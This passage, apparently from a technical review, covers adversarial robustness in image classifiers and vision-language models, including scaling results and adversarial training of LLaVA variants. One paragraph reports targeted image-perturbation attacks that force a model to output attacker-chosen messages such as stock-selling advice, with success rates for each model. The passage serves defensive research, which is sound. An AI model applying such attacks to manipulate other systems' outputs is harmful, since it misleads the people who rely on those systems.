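Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied a milder kind of robustness in 36 models, nearly all trained in the ordinary way on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks used no gradients and had no limit on the size of the change. Some changed colours, some covered parts of the picture with geometric patterns, and others replaced photographs with drawings. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change.

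Considered alone, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and a model ten times larger went with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, with a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. Fitting both together gave

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

in percentage points. By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by only about two points. The model with the lowest rate, 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images.

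The estimate for data is shaky, because the models also differ in design, training method and image quality. Larger datasets almost always helped when the CLIP architecture was the same. Still, the estimate contrasts sharply with the result from AdvXL, which used attacks in training. There, replacing ImageNet with a dataset ten times larger added 1.4 points of robustness against a much harder kind of attack, at the same model size and number of draws.

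### Training the language model on attacked images

Wang, Xie and colleagues added a second round of adversarial training when they built ΔCLIP into LLaVA. The attack changes the picture to make the language model predict the wrong next word, and the system learns to give the right answer anyway. The model trained with this second round is called Δ²LLaVA, and the one without it is ΔLLaVA. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

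| System | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement over FARE came from the encoder. The second round added 11.3 points at the larger budget and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points.

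Δ²LLaVA was also harder to force into giving an attacker's chosen answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to force six messages, such as advice to sell stocks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded in 65% of cases against LLaVA with FARE, 26.7% against LLaVA with TeCoA and 3.3% against the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255. These rates are rough because each message was tested on only ten pictures.

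The second round works only if the encoder is already robust. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed. Malik and colleagues had a similar failure. The average clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under strong attack was zero.

With the L-sized AdvXL encoder, the same kind of training raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Few attack steps were enough here too, as training with one, three and five steps gave captioning scores under attack of 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7. Updating the encoder along with the language model, instead of leaving it frozen, lowered the captioning score from 43.5 to 35.1.

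Both teams followed the training recipe for LLaVA-1.5, which makes one pass through about 665,000 instruction examples. This round of adversarial training therefore uses each example once, although some images appear in more than one example. It is far smaller than ΔCLIP's training, which used 5.76 billion draws, and took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.
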